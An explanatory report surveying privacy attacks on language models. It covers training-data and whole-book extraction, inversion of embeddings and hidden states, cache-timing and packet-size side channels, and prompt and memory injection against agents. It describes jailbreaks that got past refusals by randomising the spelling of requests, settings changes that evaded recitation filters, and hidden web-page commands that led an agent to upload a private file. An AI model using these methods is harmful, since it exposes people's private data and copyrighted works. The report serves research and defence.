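| Genotype | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Error term | Score | Probability given the dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.40 | 45 mg | 0.060 | 0.024 | 5% |
| A/G | 0.35 | 35 mg | 0.531 | 0.186 | 41% |
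| A/A | 0.25 | 25 mg | 0.992 | 0.248 | 54% |

Without the formula, the best guess is G/G, which is right 40% of the time. With it, the best guess is A/A, at 54%.

In a laboratory test on real patient data, the attack identified the VKORC1 genotype with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% for guessing from genotype frequencies alone. A model trained directly on the records to predict the genotype was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack.

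Critics of this reasoning object that most of the gain is not a leak. The gene affects the dose in everyone, so a formula fitted to other patients would support much the same guess, and a patient who never took part in the study is just as exposed as one who did. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a 2021 response by privacy and cryptography experts to a paper on US Census data, has this principle as its title.

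On this view, the attack reveals something about the participants only to the extent that it works better on them than on other people. Fredrikson and colleagues trained the formula on 2,644 patients, held back 853 others, and found the attack about 4% more accurate for the patients in the training data. The formula did leak information about individuals, but the leak was much smaller than the headline figure. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015), a follow-up on the same data, measured the attack only on the patients held back, so its success rates cannot show that the formula leaked anyone's record.

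The criticism is sound, although a patient may not care where a stranger's correct guess about their genotype came from. The source matters more when choosing a remedy, because removing one patient's record would hardly change what an attacker can infer about that patient.

### Reconstructing a face from a name

The 2014 method tries every possible value of the unknown attribute, which is impossible for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack that instead uses the confidence score face-recognition services often return with each name. The attacker starts with a name and repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image in whichever direction raises the score for that name.

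Many reconstructions took as little as 1.4 seconds, while those from the more complex models took 10 to 20 minutes. The researchers hired online workers to use the reconstructions to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three types of model, the workers chose correctly more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled came close to 95%. They did worse on the other two types but still far better than chance.

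The reconstructed face is a composite, not a copy of any one photograph. But each label in a face-recognition system stands for one person, so even a blurred composite reveals what that person looks like, and the objection about populations is weak here.

The same paper contains a clearer case of a leak about individuals. BigML, a company that hosts machine-learning models, let customers publish decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions. Some trees were trained on surveys with intimate questions. The 2014 method performed badly on these trees, wrongly classifying respondents as having watched pornographic videos in the past year almost 60% of the time. The downloadable trees also listed how many training examples had followed each path. Using those counts, the researchers had no false positives for people known to be in the training data of two published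 trees. The attack was significantly less precise for people outside the training data, which is the difference the critics ask for.

### What it means for a model to memorise text

A language model can reproduce long passages of its training data verbatim. A thousand-character passage that includes a stranger's email signature can't be explained as a general pattern in the data. Most research on recovering training data from language models has therefore focused on training-data extraction.

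*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. A passage is extractably memorised if an attacker who cannot see the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model output it word for word. It is discoverably memorised if the model outputs it when given the text that came just before it in the training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, which is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and check whether it outputs the other 50 exactly.

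Prompting with a known prefix works well because it recreates the context in which the model learned the passage. By this test, many models have memorised roughly 1% of their training data. An attacker usually lacks the prefix, though, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what an attacker could extract than to a forecast. Nasr and colleagues compared prompting with true prefixes and prompting with random snippets of Wikipedia on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, using a sample rich in memorised passages. Of the 5,010 passages the model completed from the true prefix, random prompting also recovered 1,799, or 36%. It recovered another 618 that the prefix test had missed.

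Models memorise a passage more readily if it occurs many times in the training data, or if the developer trains on the same data repeatedly. In one family of models, removing duplicates reduced the total amount of memorised text only slightly, perhaps because the method removed whole duplicate documents and left passages that were repeated across different documents.

Larger models also memorise more. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of two versions of Meta's LLaMA. In the output of the 7-billion-parameter version, 0.29% of tokens belonged to memorised passages, which contained about 628,000 distinct 50-token sequences. For the 65-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.79% and 2.9 million.

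### The arithmetic of repeated sampling

An attacker does not need a passage to be likely, only likely enough to turn up within the number of queries they can afford. Suppose the model outputs it with probability p on each query and the queries are independent. All n queries miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a passage with probability 0.001 and 1,000 queries, this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.368, or 63%. The passage appears once on average, but some batches of 1,000 contain it two or three times and others not at all. It takes about 3,000 queries to reach 95% and 4,600 to reach 99%.

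| Probability per query | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

These queries can be cheap. One OpenAI model that Nasr and colleagues tested cost $0.002 per 1,000 output tokens, so a thousand 100-token replies cost 20 cents. Because an attacker can afford to repeat a prompt many times, a developer who samples it once and sees nothing private has little evidence that the model is safe.

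Longer passages are harder to recover because the token probabilities multiply. A 50-token passage with probability 0.001 averages about 0.87 per token. At the same average, a 500-token passage has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is too low for an attacker to recover it with any feasible number of samples.

Random sampling is therefore a poor way to extract a long text. An attacker does better with a temperature of zero, which makes the model always select the most likely token. A token with probability 0.87 is always the most likely, so if every token in a 500-token passage is that probable, the model outputs the whole passage. Repeating a query at this setting adds little, because the reply will usually be the same.

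The calculation also assumes that the attacker recognises the passage when it appears. Recognising it among a thousand replies, without a copy of the training data, can be harder than getting the model to produce it.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Carlini and co-workers published the first well-known extraction study in 2021. Their main obstacle was checking whether the model's outputs were memorised. According to Nasr and colleagues, Carlini's team prompted GPT-2 with short strings from the public internet and searched Google by hand for the outputs. This laboratory test on a freely available model confirmed about 600 memorised passages, or roughly 0.00001% of the training data.

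Nasr and colleagues suspected that the figure was so low because manual checking was slow. They repeated the attack on nine open models with public training data, generated a billion tokens from each, and looked up the output in a suffix array, a sorted index that can quickly find any string in a huge text. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. To set this threshold, they had looked for overlaps with news articles written after the training data was collected. Apart from quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe.

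Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was memorised, depending on the model. For models with secret training data, the researchers built a nine-terabyte substitute from four public datasets and used it to find about 166,000 distinct memorised sequences in GPT-2's output. The earlier study's count of 600 is only roughly comparable, because one long passage can contain several 50-token sequences, but the difference suggests that the study missed most of what its method could extract.

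The attack at first seemed to fail on gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sold through its API, because only 0.02% of the output matched the nine-terabyte collection. The researchers then asked the model to repeat a single word forever. It repeated the word up to several hundred times, then produced unrelated text, much of it nonsense and some of it copied from training data.

Nasr and colleagues attacked a real product using only its ordinary API. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included paragraphs from novels, program code and contact details of private individuals. The attack worked only with single-token words, and some words were over a hundred times more effective than others.

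Developers usually join training documents end to end with a marker between them, and the model learns to disregard everything before the marker. The researchers' tentative explanation is that a long repetition has a similar effect. In LLaMA 7B, the internal values for a repeated token grew steadily more like those for the start-of-text marker. However, LLaMA did not output training data when this happened, so the explanation is incomplete.

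Training the model for conversation hid the memorised text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and prompted the same model with the true beginning of each. It completed the last 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5% of cases, while a related OpenAI model with less conversational training did so in 75%. An audit of the chat model using this standard prefix test would have missed nearly all of these passages.

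The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023, waited 90 days before publishing, and credited the company with helping to mitigate it. The attack did not work on any other production model they tried.

### Extracting whole books

More recent studies try to extract a particular long text rather than any training data the model will output. Ahmed and colleagues report that in 2025 Cooper's group got Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to reproduce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word from a short opening. Cooper's group had the model's weights, so they could use beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Commercial services rarely allow that much control, and they add filters and refusals.

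Ahmed and colleagues tested whether those safeguards prevent extraction. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models, using only the public APIs, without logprobs. They gave each model the start of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the reply matched at least 60% of the next few words in one unbroken run, they kept asking the model to continue. They supplied no further text from the book.

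Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers jailbroke them by randomly changing the request's spelling and capitalization until one version worked. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Share of book recovered | Longest passage |
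|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Settings differed between the models, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but a refused request sometimes succeeded later. Starting from the first sentences of other chapters also extracted more memorised text.

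Ahmed and colleagues counted a passage only if it contained at least 100 matching words in the right order, with very small gaps. For example, 60 matching words, one changed word and 45 more matching words count as 105, but 60 matching words with nothing similar nearby count as zero. As a control, they also tested the models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, long after the models' training data ends, and all four failed to continue its opening. This makes it unlikely that the models were just good at guessing how novels continue.

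The researchers extracted at least 94% of four books, all from Claude, and two of those were out of copyright. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. For one of the thirteen books, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, extraction failed at the first step on every model. The researchers had mostly chosen books that the open Llama model was already known to have memorised. The results prove that extensive memorisation exists in commercial models, but they are poor evidence of how common it is.

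Some filters interrupted the attack. Google's API at first stopped returning text when it detected a recitation, and Claude refused when the requested continuations were long. Changing the settings and requesting shorter replies got around these measures. Ahmed and colleagues informed the four companies on 9 September 2025, and all but xAI, the maker of Grok, acknowledged the report. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though it may have been retiring an old model as usual. On 9 December the method still worked on some systems.

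An attacker seeking a private document would be in a worse position than these researchers, who knew how each book began and had a copy to check the output against.

### Why a plausible name or number proves nothing

Language models readily produce names, addresses and reference numbers that have the right form but never occurred in their training data. Suppose the airline trained its assistant on old customer chats, and an attacker asks for the booking number of a passenger called Maria Keller and gets six digits. If 400,000 of the million possible numbers belong to live bookings, a random guess has a 40% chance of matching one, so a match is little evidence that the number came from the chats. To count as recovered training data, the number has to be Maria Keller's and has to occur in the chats.

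Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 ChatGPT outputs for anything that looked like personal information and checked each item against their nine-terabyte collection. In 85.8% of the outputs with apparent personal data, the data was real. This high proportion came from an attack designed to make the model recite its training data, and even then they could not confirm the data in one in seven such outputs.

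A failed lookup doesn't prove that the model made something up. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them, but the collection contained only 70. The unconfirmed personal details could be invented, or they could be genuine data from pages outside the collection.

Fluent prose is equally misleading as evidence of extraction. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, when asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, wrote a scene with the right characters and roughly the right events. None of the scene counted as extraction, but someone who had read the novel years ago could easily have mistaken it for the original.

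A correct answer may not come from memorised text. The product may have found it through a web search or in a retrieved document. The model may also have inferred it, as the warfarin attacker inferred a genotype, for example by working out an employee's email address from the employer's usual format. A sound test is run with search turned off and includes people or documents that were not in the training data, such as the 2025 novel.

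Attackers without the training data can rank outputs by how likely they are to be memorised. One score compares how predictable a passage is to the model with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it. Boilerplate is predictable and compresses well, but a random-looking string that is highly predictable to the model has probably been memorised. On ChatGPT's output, this method had a precision of just above 30% when Nasr and colleagues checked the results by web search, and 15% by exact match with their collection. An attacker who relied on it alone would therefore collect many false positives.

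### How courts have treated memorised text

The leading European judgment concerns the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which represents composers, songwriters and publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by memorising them in its models and by outputting them through its chatbot, according to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*. On this reasoning, memorising lyrics in a model can infringe copyright even if nobody extracts them.

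Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics but disagreed over whether the model contained a copy. Conventus Law, a legal publication, reports that the court found the lyrics too long and complex to have appeared by coincidence. Because simple questions could retrieve them, the court considered them fixed in the model, and it did not require GEMA to identify where. The court also rejected OpenAI's reliance on an exception that permits copying for text and data mining. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that the court thought the exception so clearly did not apply that it had no need to refer the point to the EU's Court of Justice.

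GEMA's lawyers turned off web search, asked for the lyrics by title and got short extracts. TechnoLlama, a technology law blog, describes the results as underwhelming: 25 consecutive words of one song, just over 70 of another, and as few as 15 of some others, mixed with invented text. Only the longest would pass the 50-token test (about 38 words) that Nasr and colleagues used, and none would meet the 100-word rule for books. But researchers set those thresholds partly to prove that a text was in the training data, which nobody disputed in this case.

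OpenAI decided to appeal. Preiss and Hersey (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, expect the appeal to focus on whether memorisation inside a model counts as reproduction. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. The EU's Court of Justice may settle some of the same questions in C-250/25, a Hungarian case already before it.

US courts had decided two comparable lawsuits by January 2026, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both courts found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. The plaintiffs in both cases failed to show that the model could output substantial parts of their books. The 2025 extractions provide that kind of evidence, though its weight may depend on how it was obtained. Ahmed and colleagues note that ease of extraction is an important consideration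 in such cases. Gemini and Grok continued the books when asked, whereas Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak.

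## Can private text be recovered from embeddings, internal states or network traffic?

When a passenger emails the airline about a refund, the search index stores an embedding of the email. The server that runs the model keeps some of its internal states (intermediate calculations) for reuse, and the encrypted reply crosses the network in packets whose sizes an eavesdropper can measure. None of this data is readable as text, but researchers have recovered short texts almost perfectly from embeddings, and exactly from internal states. Packet sizes usually reveal only the topic of a conversation, but sometimes the wording of a reply.

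### Why companies store embeddings

An application that searches by meaning embeds all its documents in advance. When a passenger asks a question, the software embeds the question too and looks for the stored vectors closest to it, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Many companies rent their vector database from a specialist host. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes an arrangement in which the owner keeps the text and sends the host only embeddings. The host then returns the index number of the best match.

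Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe a common assumption that embeddings protect privacy by design because they keep a text's meaning and discard its wording. Early attacks seemed to support this, since they recovered little more than a rough, unordered set of words.

But an embedding is large enough to encode the wording of a short text. Encoding 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 32 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 479 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers, at 32 bits each, holds 24,576 bits, about fifty times as many. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the wording it actually retains.

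### Guess, embed, compare and correct

Morris, who also led the 2023 work on inverting logprobs, and his co-workers got the first strong result with a method called vec2text. Their attacker holds an embedding e and can send any text to φ, the embedding model that produced it. The goal is the text whose embedding lies closest to e:

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e)

Nobody can try every possible text, so Morris and colleagues trained two T5 models. The first reads e and writes a rough guess. The attacker embeds the guess with φ and compares the result with e. The second model reads both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected version. The attacker embeds this version and repeats the process. With invented figures, a run might look like this:

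| Correction | Guess | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|
| None | Passenger Mary Keller wants money back | 0.88 |
| First | Maria Keller asked for a refund | 0.96 |
| Second | Maria Keller requests a refund | 1.00 |

If the embedding of a guessed text has a similarity of exactly 1 to the target embedding, the attacker can be confident that the guess is right, because two different texts almost never share an embedding. Someone who infers a system prompt from an assistant's replies can't check the guess this way.

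In a laboratory test on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with the open model GTR-base, the first guess at each passage was never exactly right. Fifty corrections recovered 41% of the passages exactly. Keeping several candidate corrections in each round and continuing from the closest ones raised that share to 92%.

Vec2text recovered 61% of 32-token web passages exactly from embeddings produced by text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial OpenAI model, but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens. It still recovered most of the individual words in the longer passages, with a token F1 of 84.

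Vec2text recovered 89% of the full names in a set of hospital notes, and 26% of the notes exactly. The notes were cut to 32 tokens and contained fake names that other researchers had inserted. The logprob inverter from the same year found only about 1% of surnames in its test on personal details. The difference is probably because vec2text repeatedly compares its guess with the target, so a wrong surname moves the guess away from the target and a later round can correct it.

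In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the published inverters and got 94% on the Wikipedia passages. They also found that an inverter can fail on texts whose length differs from that of its training texts. The released inverter for ada-002 was trained on passages of up to 128 tokens and recovered only 5% of the 32-token passages. The 61% in the original paper came from a separate inverter that its creators never released.

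The same researchers embedded real passwords from a 2015 leak and recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. However, each embedding represented only a password, so a password in a long email would probably be harder to recover.

Some text can still be recovered from the embeddings of newer commercial models. Elaasar and Lopes trained inverters for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, then tested them on texts of 60 to 80 characters with at most five corrections. Ignoring capitals and stray spaces, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions from the OpenAI model and 18.5% from Mistral's. For instructions about health, the rates were 47.4% and 31.6%. The health texts were requests to an assistant, not medical records, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may explain their higher rates. More corrections would presumably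 raise all four figures, as they did in 2023.

### Attacks that need less knowledge of the embedding model

Vec2text requires millions of texts paired with their embeddings. Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding five million passages at only $35. But the attacker has to know which model produced the stolen vectors and be able to query it.

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recovers text from embeddings without first training an inversion model. It rebuilds the text one word at a time. A small open language model generates possible next words, and the attacker's own embedding model scores them. The attacker sends only the most promising candidates to the victim's embedding model and uses the returned embeddings to refit a linear map between the two models' embeddings.

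On 200 web passages embedded with text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored 34 for matching single words, compared with 13 for vec2text. The comparison favors Zero2Text because Kim and colleagues allowed vec2text only 1,000 training pairs. It is fair for an attacker who can make few queries, but it does not show that Zero2Text outperforms a fully trained inverter.

An attacker who doesn't know the embedding model may be able to identify it. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, did so in laboratory tests from nothing but the documents a search returned. Their attacker has a copy of the same public documents and a list of candidate models, runs each query through every candidate, and compares the two sets of results A and B:

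J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the airline assistant retrieves policy pages 3, 8 and 12, and a candidate model retrieves 3, 8 and 15. They share two of four distinct pages, so J = 0.5 and the candidate is wrong. Odd queries, such as a string of random letters, help separate models that agree on ordinary questions. The method fails if the right model is missing from the list, and it would not work on the airline's private emails because the attacker has no copy of them.

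Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, assumed an attacker who has only stolen vectors and cannot identify or query the model that produced them. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate those vectors into the embedding space of a model the attacker has, using that model's embeddings of other texts. During training, one network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Training also requires that a vector translated there and back returns to its starting point, and that pairs of vectors keep their relative positions. This can work because different models arrange meanings in similar ways.

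An existing inversion method then turns the translated embeddings into text. Jha and colleagues tried this on 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company. For the best pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed some information about as many as 80% of the emails. Revealing some information is a low bar. From an email announcing that an expense report was ready for approval, the attack produced a phrase about an "upcoming expense statement", which gives the topic and little more.

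The translation also worked less well on unfamiliar material. For Wikipedia-based questions like those in its training data, the translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any other in at least 82% of cases. For hospital records and models of different families, this fell to between 1% and 60%. The attacker also needs many stolen vectors, since 50,000 worked almost as well as a million but 10,000 were nearly useless.

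Database owners can make text harder to recover by adding noise to their embeddings or rounding them. Morris and colleagues found that a little random noise cut vec2text's BLEU score to 13% of its original value while reducing search quality by only 2%. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number to 8 bits, which lowered BLEU from 59 to 19 on one dataset without harming search, but only from 36 to 27 on another. Neither result covers an attacker who prepares for these defenses. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that first trains a network to remove the noise from the embeddings, and Kim and colleagues report that standard noise-based protections did not stop Zero2Text.

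### Does an internal state identify its input?

A language model's hidden states, which it uses to predict the next word, preserve the prompt even better than search embeddings preserve the text they compress. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, the mapping from prompts to last-token hidden states is injective, meaning that two different prompts never give the same state.

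This is consistent with "3-1" and "1+1" both producing the reply "2". The two prompts produce different hidden states, and the model outputs the same word from both.

The proof treats the gap between two prompts' states as a function of the model's parameters θ:

D(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

Here r is the last hidden state, and s and s′ are the prompts. Because the model consists entirely of smooth operations, D is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting of the parameters for which D is not zero. Random starting parameters therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one. They also show that a step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, cannot map a region with volume onto a set with no volume.

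The theorem assumes a standard decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chat models, with smooth activation functions and a finite vocabulary and context length. Training must start from random parameters and last a finite number of steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. It does not establish how far apart two states will be.

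Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts on several models and found no two prompts with the same internal state. A follow-up, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), also found no matches at full precision or with the states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced some matches, and the hardest pairs to tell apart became harder as the prompts grew longer.

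Nikolaou and colleagues' SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from a model's leaked internal states, one token at a time. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so an attacker who knows the first four tokens can try candidates for the fifth until the calculated state matches the leaked one. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V attempts, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take Vᵀ. In laboratory tests on GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, in an average of 28 seconds. On a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, ten tokens took about nine minutes.

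SIPIT needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position of the prompt. A passenger who chats with the airline assistant sees neither. Even a service that returned full logprobs would expose only the state at the end of the prompt and the states during the reply. The theorem implies that the last state is enough in principle to recover the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

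Most people who can see a model's internal states are those who run it. A server saves two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them at each step. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) considers an attacker who obtains this key-value cache and the model weights, as a cloud provider could. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), the cache from a single layer is enough to recover the prompt.

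Some systems also send internal states to other parties by design. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) studies split inference, in which a phone runs part of the model and sends the intermediate values to a server, partly to avoid sending the raw text. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) examines systems in which several participants each run a few layers. In both cases, the injectivity result undermines the idea that the values are safe to share because they aren't text. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored or transmitted states should fall under the same data-protection duties as the prompt, and their experiments support this.

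### Response times from a shared cache

An outsider can sometimes learn what a cache contains from how quickly the server starts to reply. If two requests begin with the same text, the server can reuse the keys and values it saved for that opening, so the second reply starts sooner. When customers share a cache, the delay shows whether someone else has recently sent the same opening.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes an attack that uses this to recover another user's request one token at a time. Suppose a passenger has written "My booking number is" followed by six digits, and each digit is one token. The attacker sends the same words to the same assistant with each possible first digit, keeps the digit that gets the quickest response, and then does the same for the next digit. This takes at most 60 guesses, compared with up to a million for the whole number. Response times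 also vary for other reasons, so the attacker has to repeat measurements. The method works only if the attacker can guess everything that comes before the secret.

A related attack, PromptPeek, uses the order in which a server answers requests. Some servers prioritize requests that match the cache, so a correct guess moves up the queue. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* notes that the attacker needs only the capabilities of an ordinary user.

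These attacks were carried out in the laboratory, but the signal they rely on also exists on live services. *Mirage* (2026) cites an audit of commercial APIs in which response times showed when a service had reused the cached opening of a prompt. Detecting reuse is the first step toward reading another user's message, but an attacker would need to do much more to recover the text.

Giving each customer a separate cache stops the leak between customers, but openings they have in common must then be recomputed. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* proposes sharing only blocks of several tokens. With blocks of three, the booking number would take up to 2,000 guesses, and ordinary words far more. *CachePrune* (2026) shares everything except private details, which made up 0.2% of the tokens in one set of prompts, according to an automatic detector. Such a detector looks for items like names and numbers,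 and might well miss a passenger's remark that she is too ill to fly. All of these are research designs, so customers would need to ask their provider whether it keeps their caches apart.

### Packet sizes in encrypted streams

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its length. Chat services usually stream a reply as the model writes it, and if they send each token in its own packet, an eavesdropper can infer the token's length from the packet's size.

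Suppose the airline assistant sends one word per packet, each with 100 bytes of overhead (an invented figure), and replies "Your refund has been approved". Counting the spaces between words, the packets are 104, 107, 104, 105 and 109 bytes. An eavesdropper can subtract the overhead and look for likely sentences with words of those lengths. But "Your refund has been declined" produces the same sizes, so even with perfect measurements, the eavesdropper can't tell from the sizes alone whether the refund was approved or declined.

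Weiss and co-workers demonstrated this attack on the wording of replies, according to Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025). Some providers send tokens in groups, which hides the length of each one. *Whisper Leak* describes a different attack that still works against them. It uses a classifier trained on the sequence of packet sizes and the time between packets to predict the topic of the user's prompt, but it does not recover any words.

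Revealing just the topic of a conversation can harm someone if the topic is a disease or a banned political movement. But an eavesdropper who monitors many people needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. For example, a classifier might detect 90 of the 100 conversations about a topic among a million. If it also flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only 8% of the flagged conversations concern the topic. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, it raises about ten, and the share rises to 90%. An eavesdropper who watches a single person and already suspects the topic can tolerate a much weaker classifier.

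### Which route needs the least access

The table starts with the access that is easiest to obtain.

| Access | Who might have it | What it can reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account on a service whose customers share a cache | Any customer | Another user's prompt, token by token | Laboratory attacks; cache reuse measured on commercial APIs |
| A view of the network | A Wi-Fi operator, an internet provider, a government | The topic; sometimes the wording of a reply | Tests of streamed replies from several providers |
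| A stolen vector database | A thief, or the company that hosts it | Short passages word for word; roughly the subject if the embedding model is unknown | Laboratory tests, some on commercial embedding models |
| Internal states and model weights | Whoever runs the model | The exact prompt | Laboratory tests on open models |

For the airline, the vector database probably deserves the most attention, even though it is harder to reach than a shared cache. Timing and traffic attacks expose conversations only while they are happening or shortly afterwards. One theft of the database could expose years of passengers' emails, because the thief could take as long as needed to invert the embeddings.

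## How does false context change what a model does?

An attacker who can add text to a deployed model's context can influence its actions as well as its answers. In tests, false context has led agents to send cryptocurrency to the wrong address, disclose private details and replace correct answers with wrong ones. Some newer models resist planted commands well but are still much more likely to act on a false record that looks like part of their normal work.

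### A formal model of the attack

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write an agent's context at step t as a list of four parts:

cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ)

Here p is the user's prompt, d is external data such as tool results and web pages, k is fixed knowledge, and h is the history of past interactions. For the airline assistant, these are the passenger's message, the booking record, the fare rules and the notes from earlier conversations.

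Given the context cₜ, the model assigns a probability P(a | cₜ) to each possible action sequence a, and the agent carries out the most probable one. The result becomes part of the next context, for instance as a new history entry.

The attacker adds a change δ to one or more of the four parts, which gives a manipulated context:

c* = cₜ ⊕ δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ β

The symbol ⊕ stands for inserting the change δ, and β limits its size. The attacker wants P(a* | c*) to be high for some action a* that the genuine context would not justify. Direct injection, indirect injection and memory injection differ only in where the attacker inserts δ.

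| Attack | Manipulated context | In the airline assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | (p ⊕ δ, d, k, h) | The passenger types an instruction to disregard the fare rules |
| Indirect prompt injection | (p, d ⊕ δ, k, h) | An email that the assistant reads contains the instruction |
| Direct memory injection | (p, d, k, h ⊕ δ) | Someone with access to the database adds a false note |
| Indirect memory injection | (p, d, k, hₜ₋₁ ⊕ c*ₜ₋₁) | The assistant saves a manipulated message and reads it again later |

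Because the agent takes the most probable action, a small shift in the probabilities can change what it does. Suppose the true context gives "refuse" a probability of 0.55 and "refund" 0.45 (invented figures). A false note that the airline cancelled the flight reverses the outcome if it moves more than 0.05 from "refuse" to "refund". If the product samples its actions instead, the same note makes refunds more frequent, and an attacker who is refused can try again.

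Patlan and colleagues' model is more useful for sorting attacks than for predicting them. They do not say how to measure the size of the change δ. Word count would be a poor measure, since altering one digit in an account number can do more harm than adding a page of nonsense. The notation also does not explain why a language model would accept the change.

### Why models accept false context

A model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so the labels that mark each source, such as the user or a tool, are just more text in the context. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adds that the same layers process all of this text, so the architecture does not enforce the labels.

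Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far models rely on role labels. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and tool result. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's internal states. Since the text was the same under each label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

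The researchers applied this classifier to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The average probability it assigned to the model's reasoning being reasoning was 85% with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text. Inside the model, the passage's style had far more influence than its label.

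The same happened with text that sounded like a user. On four open models, the classifier still gave such text a 76% to 88% probability of being user text when it was labeled as a tool result. In an indirect prompt injection, a command in a web page arrives under the same label.

To test whether this confusion affects behaviour, the researchers hid a command in web pages telling an agent to upload a private file. They framed the command in 212 ways, some of which simply claimed that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when the classifier scored the command as least like user text, and 70% of the time when it scored the command as most like user text. This is good evidence for the explanation, but the classifier needs a model's internal states, so the researchers could use it only on open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters.

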